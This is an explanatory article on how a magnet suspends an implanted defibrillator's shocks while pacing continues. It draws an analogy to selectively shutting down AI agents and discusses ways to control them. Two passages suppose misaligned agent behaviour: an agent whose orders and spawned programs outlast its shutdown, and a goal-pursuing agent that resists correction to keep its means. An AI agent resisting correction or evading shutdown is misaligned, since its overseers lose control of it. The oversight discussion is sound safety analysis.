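# The Defibrillator Magnet as a Selective Off-Switch, and What It Offers for Shutting Down AI Agents

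## Implanted defibrillators, AI agents and the idea of switching off one function

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a battery-powered device placed under the skin of the chest, with wires running to the heart. It treats dangerously fast heart rhythms with rapid pacing or electric shocks, and most models also pace the heart when it beats too slowly, according to the American Heart Association's *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator (ICD)*. An ICD sometimes gives unnecessary shocks. Medical staff can usually stop them by placing a ring-shaped magnet on the chest over the device, while pacing for a slow heartbeat continues. People who run AI agents, which are AI models that take actions on computers, may similarly want to stop one harmful activity without shutting down everything else the agent does. Whether they can depends on how separate the agent's activities are, and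 an ICD's functions are unusually easy to separate.

### Two patients

*A Case of 25 Inappropriate Automatic Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Shocks* (Morrison, Voleti and Cannizzaro, 2023) describes a man in his 70s whose ICD began to shock him while he was sitting in a chair. He was alert when he reached the emergency department. Soon afterwards the device shocked him again, although the hospital's monitor showed a normal rhythm at a normal rate. The device had logged 25 shocks and 22 bursts of rapid pacing that morning, which the doctors attributed to probable fractures in the wires to his heart. One of the bursts made his heart actually race, at about 140 beats a minute. His blood pressure fell, and he now needed the function that had been hurting him all morning. After about two minutes, the ICD shocked his heart back into a normal rhythm.

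Staff put a magnet over the device, but the shocks continued. A second magnet on top of the first appeared to stop them. The cardiologists then turned the device off and later replaced it. The patient could probably manage without the device for a while, because it had paced his ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, only 1.3% of the time.

*Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillation Detection of Ventricular Fibrillation* (Mohammad, Mayer and colleagues, 2022) describes an 84-year-old man who depended on his implanted defibrillator (ICD) for pacing because his heart no longer carried the signal to beat from the upper chambers to the ventricles. He was treating his back pain at home with a device that sends small currents through the skin. The ICD classified the electrical noise from this device as a lethal heart rhythm and responded with one burst of rapid pacing and four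 shocks. The noise also held back his regular pacing, because an ICD does not pace when it detects what look like heartbeats. He switched the pain device off just before the fourth shock, but the ICD could no longer cancel it.

Anyone at his side would have wanted the shocks to stop and the pacing to continue, but cutting all power to the ICD would have stopped both.

### Slow hearts, fast hearts and one device for both

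An adult heart at rest usually beats between 60 and 100 times a minute, according to the Mayo Clinic. A slower rate, called bradycardia, is common in sleepers and trained athletes and is often harmless. It becomes serious when the heart no longer pumps enough oxygen-rich blood, which leaves the person dizzy, exhausted or short of breath. A pacemaker treats this with bradycardia pacing. It monitors the heart through a wire and sends a small electrical pulse to make the muscle contract if no natural beat arrives in time. Most people do not feel the pulses.

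Fast rhythms are more urgent. In ventricular tachycardia, the ventricles beat too quickly, often because an electrical wave keeps circling through the muscle. In ventricular fibrillation, they only quiver, so no blood leaves the heart. The person loses consciousness within seconds and dies without rapid treatment, as the Merck Manuals' *Ventricular Fibrillation* explains.

An ICD has two treatments for fast rhythms, together called antitachycardia therapy. One is a burst of pacing slightly faster than the tachycardia. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* (Crea, Cocuzza and colleagues, 2025) explains that the pulses enter the circuit through muscle that has recovered from the last wave and start new waves, which collide with the old one and stop it. The other treatment is a high-energy shock. Some patients compare it to a kick in the chest, according to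 *How Do Defibrillators Work*, from the US heart institute NHLBI, though people in a dangerous rhythm have often passed out before the shock comes.

An inappropriate shock is one delivered when the heart is not in a rhythm that needs it, and the patient is usually awake for it. The causes include damaged wires, outside electrical noise, and fast but less dangerous rhythms that begin in the upper chambers. Crea and colleagues report an incidence of 10% to 15% in older trials and 1.6% in a more recent observational study. Besides causing pain, an inappropriate shock can set off a dangerous rhythm. *When an Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator can Kill your Patient!* (Fontoura, Silvestrini and colleagues, 2021) reports on a 19-year-old in whom two shocks triggered by noise caused true ventricular fibrillation, which took four appropriate shocks to treat.

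Many patients could tolerate having a misfiring ICD turned off completely, at least with a defibrillator standing by. The exception is the pacing-dependent patient, whose own heartbeat is too slow or absent without pacing. Doctors test for pacing dependence by turning the pacing rate down to 30 beats a minute for at least ten seconds, or by briefly suspending pacing, and checking whether the heart produces a rhythm of at least 30 on its own. Portig, Hofacker and colleagues (2024) note in *Cardiologists' perspective on termination of pacemaker therapy* that a backup rhythm normally starts after doctors withdraw pacing from such a patient. If it is slow to start, the patient may lose consciousness, suffer organ damage or die.

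Grimm, Erdmann and colleagues (2024) used that test in *Prognosis of pacing-dependent patients with cardiovascular implantable electronic devices* and found that 27 of 231 patients with an ICD, or about 12%, were pacing-dependent. Other researchers set the threshold at 40 beats per minute, so the figure depends partly on the definition. A paramedic treating a stranger with a misfiring ICD may not know whether the patient is pacing-dependent.

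Doctors already treat switching off antitachycardia therapy and switching off pacing as separate decisions. In *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life*, al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues (2026) at Leiden's university hospital reviewed the records of 1,606 ICD patients who had died. They found that 42% had had their antitachycardia therapy deliberately switched off beforehand to spare them shocks while dying. On pacing, Portig and colleagues asked 247 German cardiologists whether they would turn off a dependent patient's pacemaker at the patient's request. For a patient within hours or days of death, 61% said they would, compared with 14% for a 75-year-old with no serious illness.

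### What an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is built around a model, usually a language model, which is a very large calculation that takes in text and produces more text. The model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that determine its output. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use.

A model alone can only produce output. The harness, an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly and acts on its output, turns it into an agent. Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses an agent to order medicines when stock runs low and to alert the pharmacist if a vaccine refrigerator warms up. The harness sends the model its instructions, the latest stock count and a list of tools, which are actions the harness can carry out, such as placing an order or sending a message. The model might then output a request, in an agreed format, to order 40 boxes of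 insulin. The harness reads the request, places the order through the pharmacy's account with the supplier, adds the supplier's reply to the model's input and calls the model again. Permissions limit which accounts and files the tools can use and how much money they can spend.

Suppose that one night the agent begins ordering large amounts of the wrong drug. Shutting down the harness stops the agent, because the model runs only when a program calls it. This doesn't cancel orders already sent, and any other program the agent has started will keep running until someone finds and stops it. The shutdown also stops the refrigerator alerts, so if nobody else is checking the temperature, the vaccines may spoil.

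### Four places to cut

The pharmacist would like to stop the orders and keep the alerts. One way is to filter the agent's outputs, checking each message or tool request before it reaches the outside world and blocking the orders. This doesn't require understanding the model, but it does require a reliable way to recognise an order. That is easy when a request names the ordering tool and much harder when the order is a sentence in an email.

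Removing permissions avoids the problem of recognition. If the pharmacy cancels the agent's account with the supplier, every order through that account fails, however the model words it. But the agent may still be able to order another way, such as by emailing the supplier's sales desk.

Engineers can also change the model's internals, either by training it further to alter its weights or by adjusting the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs. If this works, the change applies in any harness that uses the model. But a trained model uses many of the same weights to order drugs and to read thermometers, so a change aimed at the first ability can damage the second.

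Last, the pharmacist can tell the agent to stop ordering. This method takes the least effort and is the most flexible, because an instruction can carry exceptions ("nothing over £500 until Monday"). But it is only as reliable as the agent's corrigibility, the researchers' term for a disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people in charge. An agent pursuing a goal may have reason to keep the means of reaching it. The magnet works on a defibrillator without relying on any such disposition.

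### Measuring a partial stop

A selective off-switch disables one function of a system and leaves the others running, while a full stop ends all of them. The baseline function is whatever must keep working after someone uses the selective switch. In the ICD it is bradycardia pacing, and in the pharmacy it is refrigerator alerts.

A requirement that the baseline function continue should also specify how well it must work. A battery fault can permanently put some Boston Scientific pacemakers into a reduced state called Safety Mode. They still pace, but the US regulator, the FDA, warned in *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024) that this limited pacing had failed to regulate the heart properly in some patients. By March 18, 2026, the company had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the problem, according to the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*.

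Two quantities describe how good a selective off-switch is. Leakage is the share of the harm that continues after the switch is used. If the pharmacy agent was wasting £10,000 a night on wrong orders, and £500 a night still gets through by email after the pharmacy cancels the account, leakage is 5%. Collateral loss is the useful function lost along with the harmful one. If the agent used to catch 20 warm refrigerators a month and now catches 18, the pharmacy has lost a tenth of its alerts. It has also lost the agent's correct orders, just as the magnet suspends necessary shocks along with mistaken ones. Shared Health Manitoba's *C09* (2025), a protocol for paramedics in the Canadian province, therefore tells them to keep watching the heart rhythm and have an external defibrillator ready whenever they inactivate an ICD.

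A full stop, if it works, has no leakage but total collateral loss, while doing nothing has total leakage and no collateral loss. How much a selective switch can improve on these options depends on separability, the degree to which one function can be disabled without changing the others. Separability is rarely perfect, even in an ICD. A false signal on a single wire caused both the 84-year-old's shocks and his missing pacing, so a switch that stopped only the shocks would not have restored his pacing.

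### Seven questions for any selective off-switch

Anyone comparing such switches, in a chest or in a data centre, needs answers to the same seven questions.

1. What stops? The answer should cover the useful part of the disabled function as well as the harmful part.
2. What continues, and is it enough for whoever depends on it?
3. Where does the cut run? A cut between two parts that engineers built separately is a safer bet than one through a part that both functions share.
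4. Who can make it? Telec, Kłosiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *ICD‐Related Emergencies in Prehospital Care*, surveyed 340 Polish paramedics. About 53% had helped a patient during an inappropriate shock, but only 27 people, or 8%, had a magnet in their ambulance, and 23 of those magnets were improvised.
5. How do they know it worked? Some ICDs beep when a magnet takes effect. A quiet night at the pharmacy is weaker evidence, because the agent may simply have had nothing to order.
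6. How does it end? Lifting the magnet normally restores antitachycardia therapy. Undoing a change to a model's weights means having kept a copy of the old ones.
7. How does it fail? The harm may continue, as it did under the first magnet in the emergency department, or the baseline function may stop as well. For a pacing-dependent patient the second failure can be the deadlier one.

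## The ring magnet: how it stops shocks and leaves pacing running

When a sensor inside the ICD detects the magnet's field, the device's software suspends antitachycardia therapy, including shocks, and leaves pacing on.

### From magnetic field to suspended shocks

Medtronic, one of five major ICD manufacturers, supplies a ring magnet that Medical Xpress (2021) describes as 3 inches across and 5/8 of an inch thick, with a field of 90 gauss at 1.5 inches. The Earth's field is about half a gauss. According to Abbott's *Effects of Cell Phones and Cell Towers* (2021), the industry standard is for ICDs to ignore fields below 10 gauss, so a ring taped to the skin is normally more than strong enough to affect the device.

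Older ICDs detect the field with a reed switch, a pair of thin metal strips that the field pulls together to close a circuit. Others use a Hall sensor, which runs a current through a small conductor. A magnetic field at right angles to the current pushes the moving charges to one side, producing a voltage that the device can measure. A 2017 review, *Cardiovascular implantable electronic devices*, reported that Hall sensors had replaced reed switches, which engineers considered unreliable. That may have been premature, since *When the All-Purpose Tool Fails* (Kreimer, Korthals and colleagues, 2025) still describes both designs.

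The sensor sends its signal to the firmware, the program stored in the device. The firmware may first filter the signal to avoid reacting to a stray field. If its settings allow, it then enters magnet mode. In most ICDs, this mode suspends the detection of fast rhythms, so the device delivers no shocks or bursts of rapid pacing, but bradycardia pacing continues. When the magnet is removed, the ICD returns to its programmed operation, according to Medtronic's *Magnet Operation* (2024). This doesn't require a programmer, the external computer specialists use to change an implanted device's settings.

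Kreimer and colleagues tested this on the bench by connecting 15 ICDs from the five manufacturers to a heart simulator, placing a magnet over each and simulating ventricular fibrillation. In one recording from an Abbott device without the magnet, the ICD treated a simulated tachycardia with a burst of pacing, the rhythm degenerated into fibrillation, and a shock restored a normal beat. In a second recording from the device, the researchers applied the magnet after the burst, and the fibrillation continued. Four manufacturers' devices responded to the magnet at once, while Biotronik's took several minutes if someone had just checked them with a programmer.

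The magnet's effect depends on the firmware's settings. Doctors can set an Abbott ICD to ignore magnets. Boston Scientific's *Physician's Technical Manual* gives three options, called Inhibit Therapy, Store EGM and Off. With Store EGM, a magnet makes the device save a recording of the heart's electrical activity without suspending anything, so a patient who feels palpitations at home can hold a magnet to the chest and capture the rhythm for the doctor. After one recording, or after 60 days without one, the setting changes automatically to Inhibit Therapy. The manual warns that the patient should then stop using the magnet, because it could now switch off the protection against a lethal rhythm.

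Some Medtronic programmers have a magnet in the head that a technician lays on the patient's chest. The ICD ignores this magnet while communicating through the head, but if the programmer is communicating wirelessly, the same head in the same place suspends detection.

### One lead, two kinds of pacing

An ICD can send both the single pulses that support a slow heart and the rapid bursts that interrupt a fast one through the same lead, the insulated wire that connects the device to the heart. Boston Scientific's single-chamber ICDs, for example, pace, sense and treat fast rhythms in one ventricle, and some models do all three through a single lead.

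Suppose doctors have set such a device to keep the heart beating at least 60 times a minute. If a second passes without a beat, the ICD sends one small pulse. If the ventricles start racing at 180 beats a minute, it sends perhaps eight similar pulses in quick succession. A magnet placed over the device stops these bursts but not the single pulses.

The magnet stops the bursts of pacing that treat a fast heartbeat and leaves the pacing for a slow heartbeat running. It can do this because engineers wrote the two as separate procedures, and the firmware determines what a pulse is for before the device delivers it. Boston Scientific's ICDs, for example, have a Tachy Mode and a Brady Mode, and doctors can turn either one off. Cutting the hardware could not separate the two. Disconnecting the lead would end both kinds of pacing. Disabling only the capacitor, which stores the energy for a shock,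 would leave the bursts running, and bursts can do harm. One set off a real tachycardia in the man who received 25 shocks in a morning.

The pharmacy agent's harness could make a similar check and refuse every call to the ordering tool, because each such call, like a pacing pulse, comes with its purpose already identified.

### The same magnet on a pacemaker

Under a magnet, most pacemakers stop responding to the heart's own beats and pace at a fixed rate, which doctors call asynchronous pacing. In Medtronic's pacemakers the rate is 85 beats a minute, or 65 when the battery is due for replacement, so a magnet can also quickly test the battery. Other manufacturers use rates of up to 100.

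Fixed-rate pacing protects pacing-dependent patients from electrical noise because the pacemaker does not respond to its input, so noise cannot register as heartbeats. But its pulses can compete with the heart's natural beats. Most patients tolerate this well, according to *Interference by Modern Smartphones and Accessories with Cardiac Pacemakers and Defibrillators*, but in extremely rare cases a badly timed pulse sets off a life-threatening rhythm.

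A magnet does not start fixed-rate pacing on an ICD, as it does on a pacemaker. *Impact of magnetic fields from tablets, laptops, smartphones, and household/leisure magnets*, a 2025 study, explains that designers expected pacemakers to need protection from interference and ICDs to need a temporary pause in tachycardia treatment. Many patients need both. If the 84-year-old had had an ordinary pacemaker, a magnet would probably have restored his pacing despite the noise from his pain-relief device, but it could not do so on his ICD.

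The magnet leaves an ICD's pacing as it was, including its weakness to noise, and nobody can use the magnet to turn pacing off. A paramedic who mistakes a pacemaker for an ICD and applies a magnet will usually speed up the patient's heart rather than stop it.

### How five manufacturers' ICDs respond

Defibrillators from different manufacturers respond to a magnet in the same basic way, but the details differ enough to confuse someone who doesn't know which device the patient has. The table below draws mainly on a review by Özkartal, Demarchi and colleagues (2022), *Perioperative Management of Patients with Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*.

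| Manufacturer | What the magnet suspends | Bradycardia pacing | Can doctors make the ICD ignore magnets? | Sound | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | Detection and therapy | Unchanged | Yes | Newer models: a 4-second tone on placement and a higher 6-second tone on removal | On newer models, therapy resumes only when the removal tone ends |
| Biotronik | Detection and therapy | Unchanged | No | None | Therapy resumes after eight hours under the magnet |
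| Boston Scientific | Therapy only; detection continues ("monitor only") | Unchanged | Yes | Most models: beeps throughout if therapy was on beforehand, a steady tone if it was already off | On some older models, therapy stays off after removal |
| Medtronic | Detection and therapy | Unchanged | No | A steady 10-second tone if all is well, or 30 seconds of alternating tones for a fault alert | No tones in the first six hours after implantation |
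| Microport | Detection and therapy | Stronger pulses (6 volts for 1 millisecond); older models also change the rate | No | None | Therapy may stay off for up to 2.5 minutes after removal if the ICD was charging just before placement |

Microport's ICDs are the exception to the rule that a magnet leaves pacing unchanged. They continue to pace, but the magnet makes the pulses stronger, which can make the diaphragm twitch, and turns off the sensor that raises the pacing rate during exercise.

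The sounds are the only immediate sign that the magnet has taken effect, but they are unreliable, because silence doesn't always mean the magnet is misplaced. Boston Scientific's beeping usually lasts as long as the magnet is in place, so if it stops, the magnet has probably slipped. Medtronic's tone stops after 10 or 30 seconds even if the magnet is still in place. Two manufacturers' devices make no sound at all. A strong magnetic field can also damage the beeper, and Boston Scientific warns that patients permanently lose the sound after an MRI scan.

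Devices also vary more in how they leave magnet mode than manufacturers suggest. Abbott says its devices return to normal operation immediately, but Özkartal and colleagues report that Abbott's newer models finish their six-second tone first. This delay rarely matters, but a patient in ventricular fibrillation loses consciousness in about six seconds.

### How often ICDs shock by mistake

Inappropriate shocks still happen, but they have become less common as doctors have learned to program ICDs to wait longer before treating. In the MADIT II trial, which began in 1997, 13% of patients with an ICD had an inappropriate shock within two years, according to *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*. *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy*, a 2024 study, followed patients at one hospital for a median of more than four years. One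 in eight received an appropriate shock, and inappropriate shocks were about five times rarer, which implies a rate of roughly 2% to 3%.

Newer types of ICD have had higher rates of inappropriate shocks. An extravascular ICD has its lead under the breastbone instead of inside the heart, which avoids some of the complications of a wire in a vein but makes the heart's electrical signal harder to read. *Performance and Safety of the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through Long-Term Follow-Up* reports that 9.8% of patients in the device's main trial had an inappropriate shock within a year and 17.5% within three years. The manufacturer then added software to recognise the most common false signal. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*, published in September 2026, reports a one-year rate of 7.1% in a registry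 of patients treated after the device's approval. Young patients also have higher rates. *Outcomes for patients implanted with a cardioverter-defibrillator at <19 years of age*, a Swedish national study from 2025, found inappropriate shocks in 25 of 120 patients, or 21%.

The lasting harm from these shocks is less clear than the pain. Crea and colleagues cite a finding from MADIT II that patients who had an inappropriate shock were twice as likely to die. But sicker hearts produce more of the fast rhythms that trigger inappropriate shocks, so the shock may be a sign of danger rather than its cause. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* describes a later analysis of five trials that supports this reading, because it linked a higher risk of death only to the first appropriate shock. The case for the magnet therefore rests mostly on preventing pain, distress and the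 occasional shock that sets off a dangerous rhythm, which is enough to justify using it.

If needed shocks are about five times as common as mistaken ones, as in the one-hospital study, anyone called to a patient whose ICD has fired should first assume that the device is working.

### An ambulance call

Suppose an ambulance crew finds a 70-year-old woman sitting on her sofa, awake and frightened. Her ICD has shocked her four times in half an hour. The number of shocks alone doesn't show that the device is faulty, because she could be having an electrical storm, in which case every shock may be saving her life. *Management of patients with an electrical storm or clustered ventricular arrhythmias* (Lenarczyk, Zeppenfeld and colleagues, 2024) defines a storm as three or more sustained dangerous rhythms within 24 hours, at least five minutes apart, each needing treatment to end it. Storms affect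 10% to 30% of patients who received an ICD because they had already survived a dangerous rhythm.

The crew therefore attaches a heart monitor before using a magnet. Under Metro Regional EMS's *Patient Treatment Protocols* (2024), which apply in part of Oregon, crews must phone a supervising doctor and confirm that the heart is in its normal rhythm and that the ICD is shocking it anyway. Montgomery County, Maryland, sets a similar test. The ICD must have delivered three or more distinct shocks and be obviously malfunctioning, and the crew must have witnessed at least one inappropriate shock. This means the woman's ICD has to shock her at least once more, while she is on the monitor, before the crew can use the magnet.

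The Oregon protocol also rules out using a magnet for many inappropriate shocks. The most common cause of these shocks is a fast rhythm from the upper chambers, such as atrial fibrillation, that the ICD mistakes for a ventricular one. A patient in rapid atrial fibrillation doesn't have a normal rhythm on the monitor, and her ICD isn't obviously broken, so she wouldn't qualify for a magnet even if her shocks were unnecessary. This restriction seems deliberate, because the two kinds of fast rhythm are hard to tell apart in a patient's home, and a crew that mistook a ventricular rhythm for an atrial one would disable a working ICD when the patient needed it.

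Montgomery County warns its crews that they must not disable a properly functioning ICD, even during a resuscitation, because its wires run directly into the heart and its shocks may work better than those from pads on the chest. Crews should deliver their own shocks as usual and let the ICD deliver its shocks too. The county allows the magnet in one other case, when the ICD is still firing after the crew has ended a resuscitation.

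Suppose the monitor shows a normal rhythm and the ICD shocks the woman a fifth time. A crew member feels for the device, usually below the left collarbone, lays the ring directly over it and tapes it down. Under the Oregon protocol, crews disregard any tones. This is defensible for a crew that doesn't know the manufacturer, since the same steady tone can mean different things on different devices, but it means ignoring the quickest evidence that the magnet is working. The crew then has to judge by whether the shocks stop, and a misfiring ICD may pause for minutes on its own.

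From then on, the woman's ICD will not treat a dangerous rhythm, so the crew has to be ready to do so. Southern Health's *Magnet use in Patients with an Implantable Cardiac Defibrillator* (2015), a guideline for hospitals in part of Manitoba, calls for continuous monitoring with an external defibrillator nearby. If a dangerous rhythm appears, staff can remove the magnet so that the ICD can treat the rhythm, or use the external defibrillator. But the Oregon protocol prohibits crews, in capital letters, from removing a magnet that is working.

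Each instruction suits a different fault. If the ICD is working and the false signal came from outside it, lifting the magnet restores a good defibrillator within seconds. If a broken lead caused the false signal, the ICD may misread the new rhythm too, and the external defibrillator is the better choice. An ambulance crew usually can't tell which fault it has but does carry a defibrillator, which favours leaving the magnet on, provided the pads are already in place.

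Southern Health also lets staff use a magnet to suspend shocks that are appropriate by the ICD's settings but aren't solving the problem, which Montgomery County's rule would forbid. This can happen when a patient stays awake with a stable blood pressure during a slow ventricular tachycardia while the ICD shocks them again and again. On a doctor's instruction, staff may apply the magnet until drugs take effect, but they must remove it at once if the patient becomes confused or unstable. The rules probably differ because a hospital has a doctor at the bedside.

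Some ambulance services don't use the magnet. Miami-Dade Fire Rescue's *Automatic Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators (AICD)* (2017) has crews confirm that the shocks are inappropriate, consider a sedative and drive to the hospital. This removes the risk of disabling a working ICD but leaves the patient exposed to more shocks on the way. The Oregon protocol describes devices that don't respond to a magnet as "special units" for people who work near magnetic fields, but many are probably ordinary ICDs whose magnet response a doctor has turned off.

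### In the operating theatre

Surgeons often cut tissue and seal blood vessels with an electric current, and an ICD can mistake that current for ventricular fibrillation. A shock may then make the patient jerk at a critical moment. The risk of interference depends heavily on where the surgeon is working. Biotronik (2024) reproduces figures from a hospital registry in which interference occurred in 18 of 40 operations on the chest, 10 of 29 on the head or neck, 2 of 67 on the abdomen or pelvis, and none of 143 below the top of the hip bone. Özkartal and colleagues write that an ICD needs more than five to ten seconds to detect and treat a fast rhythm, so surgeons can avoid many false detections by keeping each burst of current under five seconds, with pauses in between.

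Where interference is likely, the team can tape a magnet over the ICD or have a specialist reprogram it beforehand. Özkartal and colleagues prefer the magnet for most patients. If a real tachycardia starts, the anaesthetist lifts the magnet and the ICD can treat it, often with a painless burst of pacing, which stops 80% to 90% of ventricular tachycardias. Reprogramming requires a specialist, who may not be available. Somebody also has to remember to reverse it, whereas a magnet taped to the patient's chest is hard to forget. A patient who goes home with therapy still off has an ICD that will not respond to a cardiac arrest.

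In patients who depend on pacing, the surgeon's current can suppress pacing as well as trigger shocks, and a magnet prevents only the shocks. American guidelines from 2024, as Kreimer and colleagues summarise them, therefore recommend a magnet for ICD patients who don't depend on pacing, when the operation is above the navel. For those who do, they recommend that a specialist turn off antitachycardia therapy and set the ICD to pace at a fixed rate. Boston Scientific's devices combine these two changes in a setting called Electrocautery Protection Mode. Özkartal and colleagues also favour reprogramming when the surgeon needs to work near the device, when the patient's position might dislodge the magnet, or when the ICD adjusts its pacing to the patient's activity. Electrical current or a ventilator can trigger the sensor that detects activity, making the ICD pace the heart too fast.

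In patients who depend on pacing, the team has to leave pacing on and also protect it from whatever is causing the harmful shocks.

Reprogramming also means that nobody can turn the shocks back on by lifting a magnet, so the patient needs continuous monitoring until a specialist restores the settings. Boston Scientific's MRI mode likewise turns off tachycardia treatment, and doctors may use it only in patients they judge able to go without that protection for the whole scan.

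### At the end of life

A dying person's heart may fall into rhythms that an ICD treats. The shocks can't reverse the underlying illness, but a conscious patient feels them and the family sees them. Ideally, a specialist turns off antitachycardia therapy in advance with a programmer. If nobody has done so and no specialist can come in time, a nurse can tape a magnet over the device. Southern Health's guideline allows this when death is imminent, and it exempts these patients from the rule requiring monitoring and a nearby defibrillator. Those precautions are meant to prevent a death that, in this case, the patient and doctors have accepted. On a Biotronik device, someone has to lift the magnet and put it back within eight hours.

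Doctors are much less willing to stop pacing than shocks, especially when the patient isn't already dying, as the survey of German cardiologists showed. This is partly because stopping shocks brings relief, whereas stopping pacing may add breathlessness, fatigue or fainting to a patient's last days. A patient whose shocks are off will live on as before unless a dangerous rhythm occurs, which may never happen. But a pacing-dependent patient may die within minutes of losing pacing, and the doctor who pressed the button may feel like the cause. Pacing also doesn't usually prolong dying, because heart muscle eventually stops responding to the pulses.

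People disagree about whether these differences justify a moral line. One argument for treating the two alike is that a competent patient may refuse any treatment, including one already running, and that the illness causes the death that follows. On this view, pacing is no different from a ventilator, which doctors withdraw at a patient's request even when death will come quickly. The opposing argument is that a pacemaker implanted years ago has become part of the patient's body, so turning it off is more like causing a new injury than ending a treatment. But the same argument would apply to an ICD's shock function, which has been in the body just as long, and few doctors object to turning that off. The speed and certainty of death seem to explain the reluctance to turn off pacing better than anything about the device.

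A nurse can use a magnet to suspend the shocks without having to decide whether to end pacing. The magnet cannot turn off the pacing, which requires a programmer and someone authorised to use it.

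## How the magnet has failed: stuck switches, misplaced magnets and stray fields

The magnet can fail in two opposite ways. An ICD may keep shocking a patient despite a magnet on the chest, or it may stop treating fast rhythms when nobody meant it to. Continuing shocks are painful, but everyone in the room notices them. A patient can't feel that the ICD has stopped treating fast rhythms, and may die when a dangerous one starts.

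### Shocks that continue under a magnet

The magnet works only if its field reaches the sensor, the sensor reacts, and the firmware acts on the signal. Doctors and manufacturers have reported failures at all three steps.

*Appropriate Delivery of Antitachyarrhythmia Therapy Despite Magnet Placement Over Implanted Cardioverter-Defibrillator* (Gajendran, Contractor and colleagues, 2021) describes a 52-year-old man under anaesthetic for bowel surgery, with a magnet taped over the centre of his Abbott ICD. Before the surgeons made a cut, his heart went into ventricular fibrillation, and the ICD shocked it back to a normal rhythm before anyone tried to lift the magnet. He needed that shock, but the magnet should have prevented it. The device had logged six separate detections of the magnet, although nobody had moved it. The same intermittent detection during surgery could have allowed a mistaken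 shock.

Abbott's technical staff blamed the magnet's position. The company recommends placing the ring off-centre, with its curve over the left or right side of the device. Biotronik recommends placing the hole of the ring slightly above the top of the casing, and the other three manufacturers recommend placing the magnet in the middle. The advice also varies between generations of Boston Scientific's subcutaneous ICD, which has no wires inside the heart. Özkartal and colleagues write that the first generation needs a magnet over its centre and later ones need it over the top part or the lower edge.

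Experts disagree about how much this matters. In *Expert Clarifies Complexity of Unintended ICD Firing* (Addleman and Thompson, 2016), an exchange of letters, the anaesthetist Robert Addleman describes a shoulder operation in which an ICD from St Jude Medical, now part of Abbott, fired under a centred magnet while the surgeon was using electric current. Addleman suspected the magnet's position. Annemarie Thompson, an anaesthetist at Duke University, replied that position was the least likely cause, because a ring magnet is several times stronger than it needs to be. She thought moving the arm had probably shifted the tissue under the magnet. She also suggested that someone might have set the device to ignore magnets.

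Neither of Thompson's explanations fits the bowel patient well. He was lying on his back, the operation hadn't started, and his ICD responded to the magnet intermittently. So position probably matters for some Abbott devices, though the evidence is little more than one device's log and the manufacturer's interpretation of it.

A weak field may also explain why the man who received 25 shocks in a morning seemed to need two magnets. Morrison and colleagues note that nobody had moved the first magnet, and suggest that the added strength of the second may have helped to operate the ICD's reed switch. Thompson notes that very obese patients sometimes need a second magnet. But the shocks may have stopped by coincidence, because false signals from a broken lead come and go. Adding a magnet takes a few seconds, so staff can reasonably try it without knowing which explanation is right.

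The sensor itself can be at fault. In March 2005 St Jude recalled 1,488 ICDs because it had set the sensitivity of a magnetic switch incorrectly, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall* (2005). A patient with one of these devices could have received an unneeded shock during surgery. The anaesthetist would have had little warning, since St Jude's ICDs made no sound when they detected a magnet.

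At the third step, the firmware may ignore a magnet that the sensor has detected, sometimes because a doctor has set it to do so. *Perioperative Management of Patients With Devices* (Crossley, 2011), a consensus statement by American heart-rhythm specialists and anaesthetists, therefore recommends that the team that looks after the ICD tell the surgical team beforehand whether its magnet response is on. According to the statement, a mistaken shock to an anaesthetised patient will probably do no harm beyond making the muscles contract, although a sudden movement can matter in delicate surgery.

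In bench tests, Kreimer and colleagues found that the magnet also had no effect at first on any of the seven Biotronik ICDs if someone had just checked them with a programmer. Four began to respond after five minutes and three after seven. Until then they continued to deliver bursts of pacing and shocks, and reapplying the magnet made no difference. The eight ICDs from other manufacturers responded at once.

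Suppose a specialist checks a patient's Biotronik ICD outside the operating theatre, then leaves with the programmer. Two minutes later, the anaesthetist tapes on a magnet and the surgeon starts work. The check, which was meant to make the operation safer, has left the patient exposed to mistaken shocks for several minutes. Before leaving, the specialist could easily have prevented this by using the programmer to turn off antitachycardia therapy directly.

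Kreimer and colleagues knew of no earlier report of this delay, from manufacturers or anyone else. They suggest that it may protect patients from losing therapy by accident, but they don't know the cause. Medtronic, by contrast, tells doctors that its devices ignore magnets while communicating with a programmer or in MRI mode, so staff can plan for those exceptions.

Shocks can also return when Biotronik's eight-hour limit expires. According to the instructions that Gajendran and colleagues reproduce, if nobody has lifted and replaced the magnet by then, staff must keep it at least a metre away for five minutes before it will work again. A dying patient could receive a shock in those five minutes. Kreimer and colleagues think it impractical for carers to keep lifting the magnet, and recommend using the eight hours to find a specialist who can turn off the shocks with a programmer.

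### Switches stuck in the closed position

On June 24, 2005, Guidant (2005), which Boston Scientific later bought, warned doctors that the magnetic switch in several of its ICD models could stick closed, as if a magnet lay permanently on the patient's chest. The ICD might then no longer treat fast rhythms, and its battery would run down sooner. Guidant had confirmed four cases among about 46,000 devices and suspected a fifth. In the four patients with implanted devices, tones from the device alerted them or their doctors, and surgeons replaced it. Guidant knew of no other injuries.

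Pacing for a slow heart continued, according to the British regulator's alert, which appears in ICIJ's *Safety Alert Or Field Safety Notices for Guidant implantable cardioverter defibrillators*. (The ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, keeps a database of faulty medical devices.) The fault separated pacing from defibrillation, as the magnet does, which would have mattered greatly to any pacing-dependent patient among the four.

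Guidant recommended that doctors consider turning off the setting called Enable Magnet Use. The firmware would then ignore the switch, so a stuck switch could do no harm. But it would also ignore a real magnet, so an ambulance crew could no longer use one to stop mistaken shocks. Guidant's public notice didn't mention this drawback, but the British regulator explained that doctors would need a programmer to suspend therapy. It also told hospitals to consider removing the device if the new setting didn't suit the patient.

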